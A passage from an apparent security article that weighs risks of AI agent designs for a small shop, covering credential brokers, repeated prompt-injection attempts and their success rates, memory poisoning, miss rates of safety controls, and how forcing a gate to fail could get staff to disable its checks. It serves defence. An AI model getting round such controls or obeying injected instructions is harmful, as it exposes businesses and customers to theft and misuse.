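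Losing 1,000 secrets in a day can be much worse than losing them one at a time. A security team that could replace ten keys in a morning would be overwhelmed, and customers' products would stop working, as they did after the Composio breach. With these figures, though, the single broker does more harm on average only if a total loss is more than 10,000 times as bad as losing one secret. A large company might judge that it isn't, but it could well be for a small company that would go out of business after such a breach.

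Infisical's argument has more support than the table suggests, because separate agents aren't really independent. They probably run the same software, and a poisoned package like LiteLLM's could collect keys from all of them. If the chance of that were 0.2% a year, the company with no broker would be twice as likely to lose everything as the company with one.

The 0.1% estimate for the broker may be too low, because a store of 1,000 keys attracts more capable attackers than a single agent does. If this raised the broker's risk to 1% a year, its average loss would be ten secrets a year, the same as without it. The table also counts only theft of secrets, not their misuse through hijacked agents.

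Ten brokers keep the low average and make a total loss very unlikely. This fits Galluzzo and Regenscheid's advice to limit each signing key to a small group of customers. Using ten brokers works only if they have different administrators and don't all install the same faulty update on the same day. Ten brokers also take more work to maintain, and a company that neglected some of them might face a higher risk for each.

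Concentrating credentials in the broker hardly matters for the shop, which has one agent and four credentials. All four were already in one place, and the broker moves them to a safer one. The decision matters much more for a company like Composio.

### Attackers who try again

The calculations so far cover a single attempt, but most attackers can try more than once. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting each time, the success rate was 5% to 6%.

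The shop's three independent layers also let through one attempt in a thousand. If each attempt independently had that chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. An attacker who learned from each refusal might do better.

Blocked attempts are therefore useful warnings. If the shop shuts an attacker out after ten failures, the chance of success stays at about 1%. If a layer blocks attacks without alerting anyone, the attacker can keep practicing. The agencies similarly recommend prioritizing reviews of high-risk incidents, including those in which a guardrail was triggered or a reviewer refused an action.

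### Miss rates that nobody knows

The shop would struggle to replace the invented figures with real ones. Measured miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode ranged from 5.7% to 81%, depending on the test. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as a false note planted in an agent's memory for later use. Chu also sorted the research into 28 combinations of system layer and timescale. Seven had no published defence, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of those.

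Errors in the estimates multiply in the independent design. If all three of the shop's miss rates are really twice as high, that design's risk is 0.008, eight times the original estimate. With the shared server, the same error raises the risk only from about 0.021 to 0.028, because that risk depends mostly on the chance of a takeover, which is at least as hard to estimate as the miss rates.

The shop should therefore trust the comparison between designs more than any single result. With these miss rates, the shared server is the larger danger if its chance of being compromised is above about one in a thousand. Few small businesses could honestly claim that their server is safer than that against someone trying to break in.

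### The cost in lost service

Extra layers also give the refund agent more ways to stop working. Suppose each of the three controls is available 99.5% of the time and the agent needs all of them. If they share a server and always go down together, the agent is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. Running them on separate servers protects the shop from attackers, but if they then fail independently, the downtime roughly triples to about 131 hours a year.

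The agencies recommend that agents stop and call for a person when something is uncertain, but also that they keep some functions running when others fail. The shop can do both. While the gate is down, the agent can keep reading complaints and preparing refunds, which wait in a queue. Staff will want to clear that queue by switching the gate off, particularly in the week before Christmas. If they can do that whenever the gate fails, an attacker could avoid its checks by making it fail and waiting for staff to switch it off.
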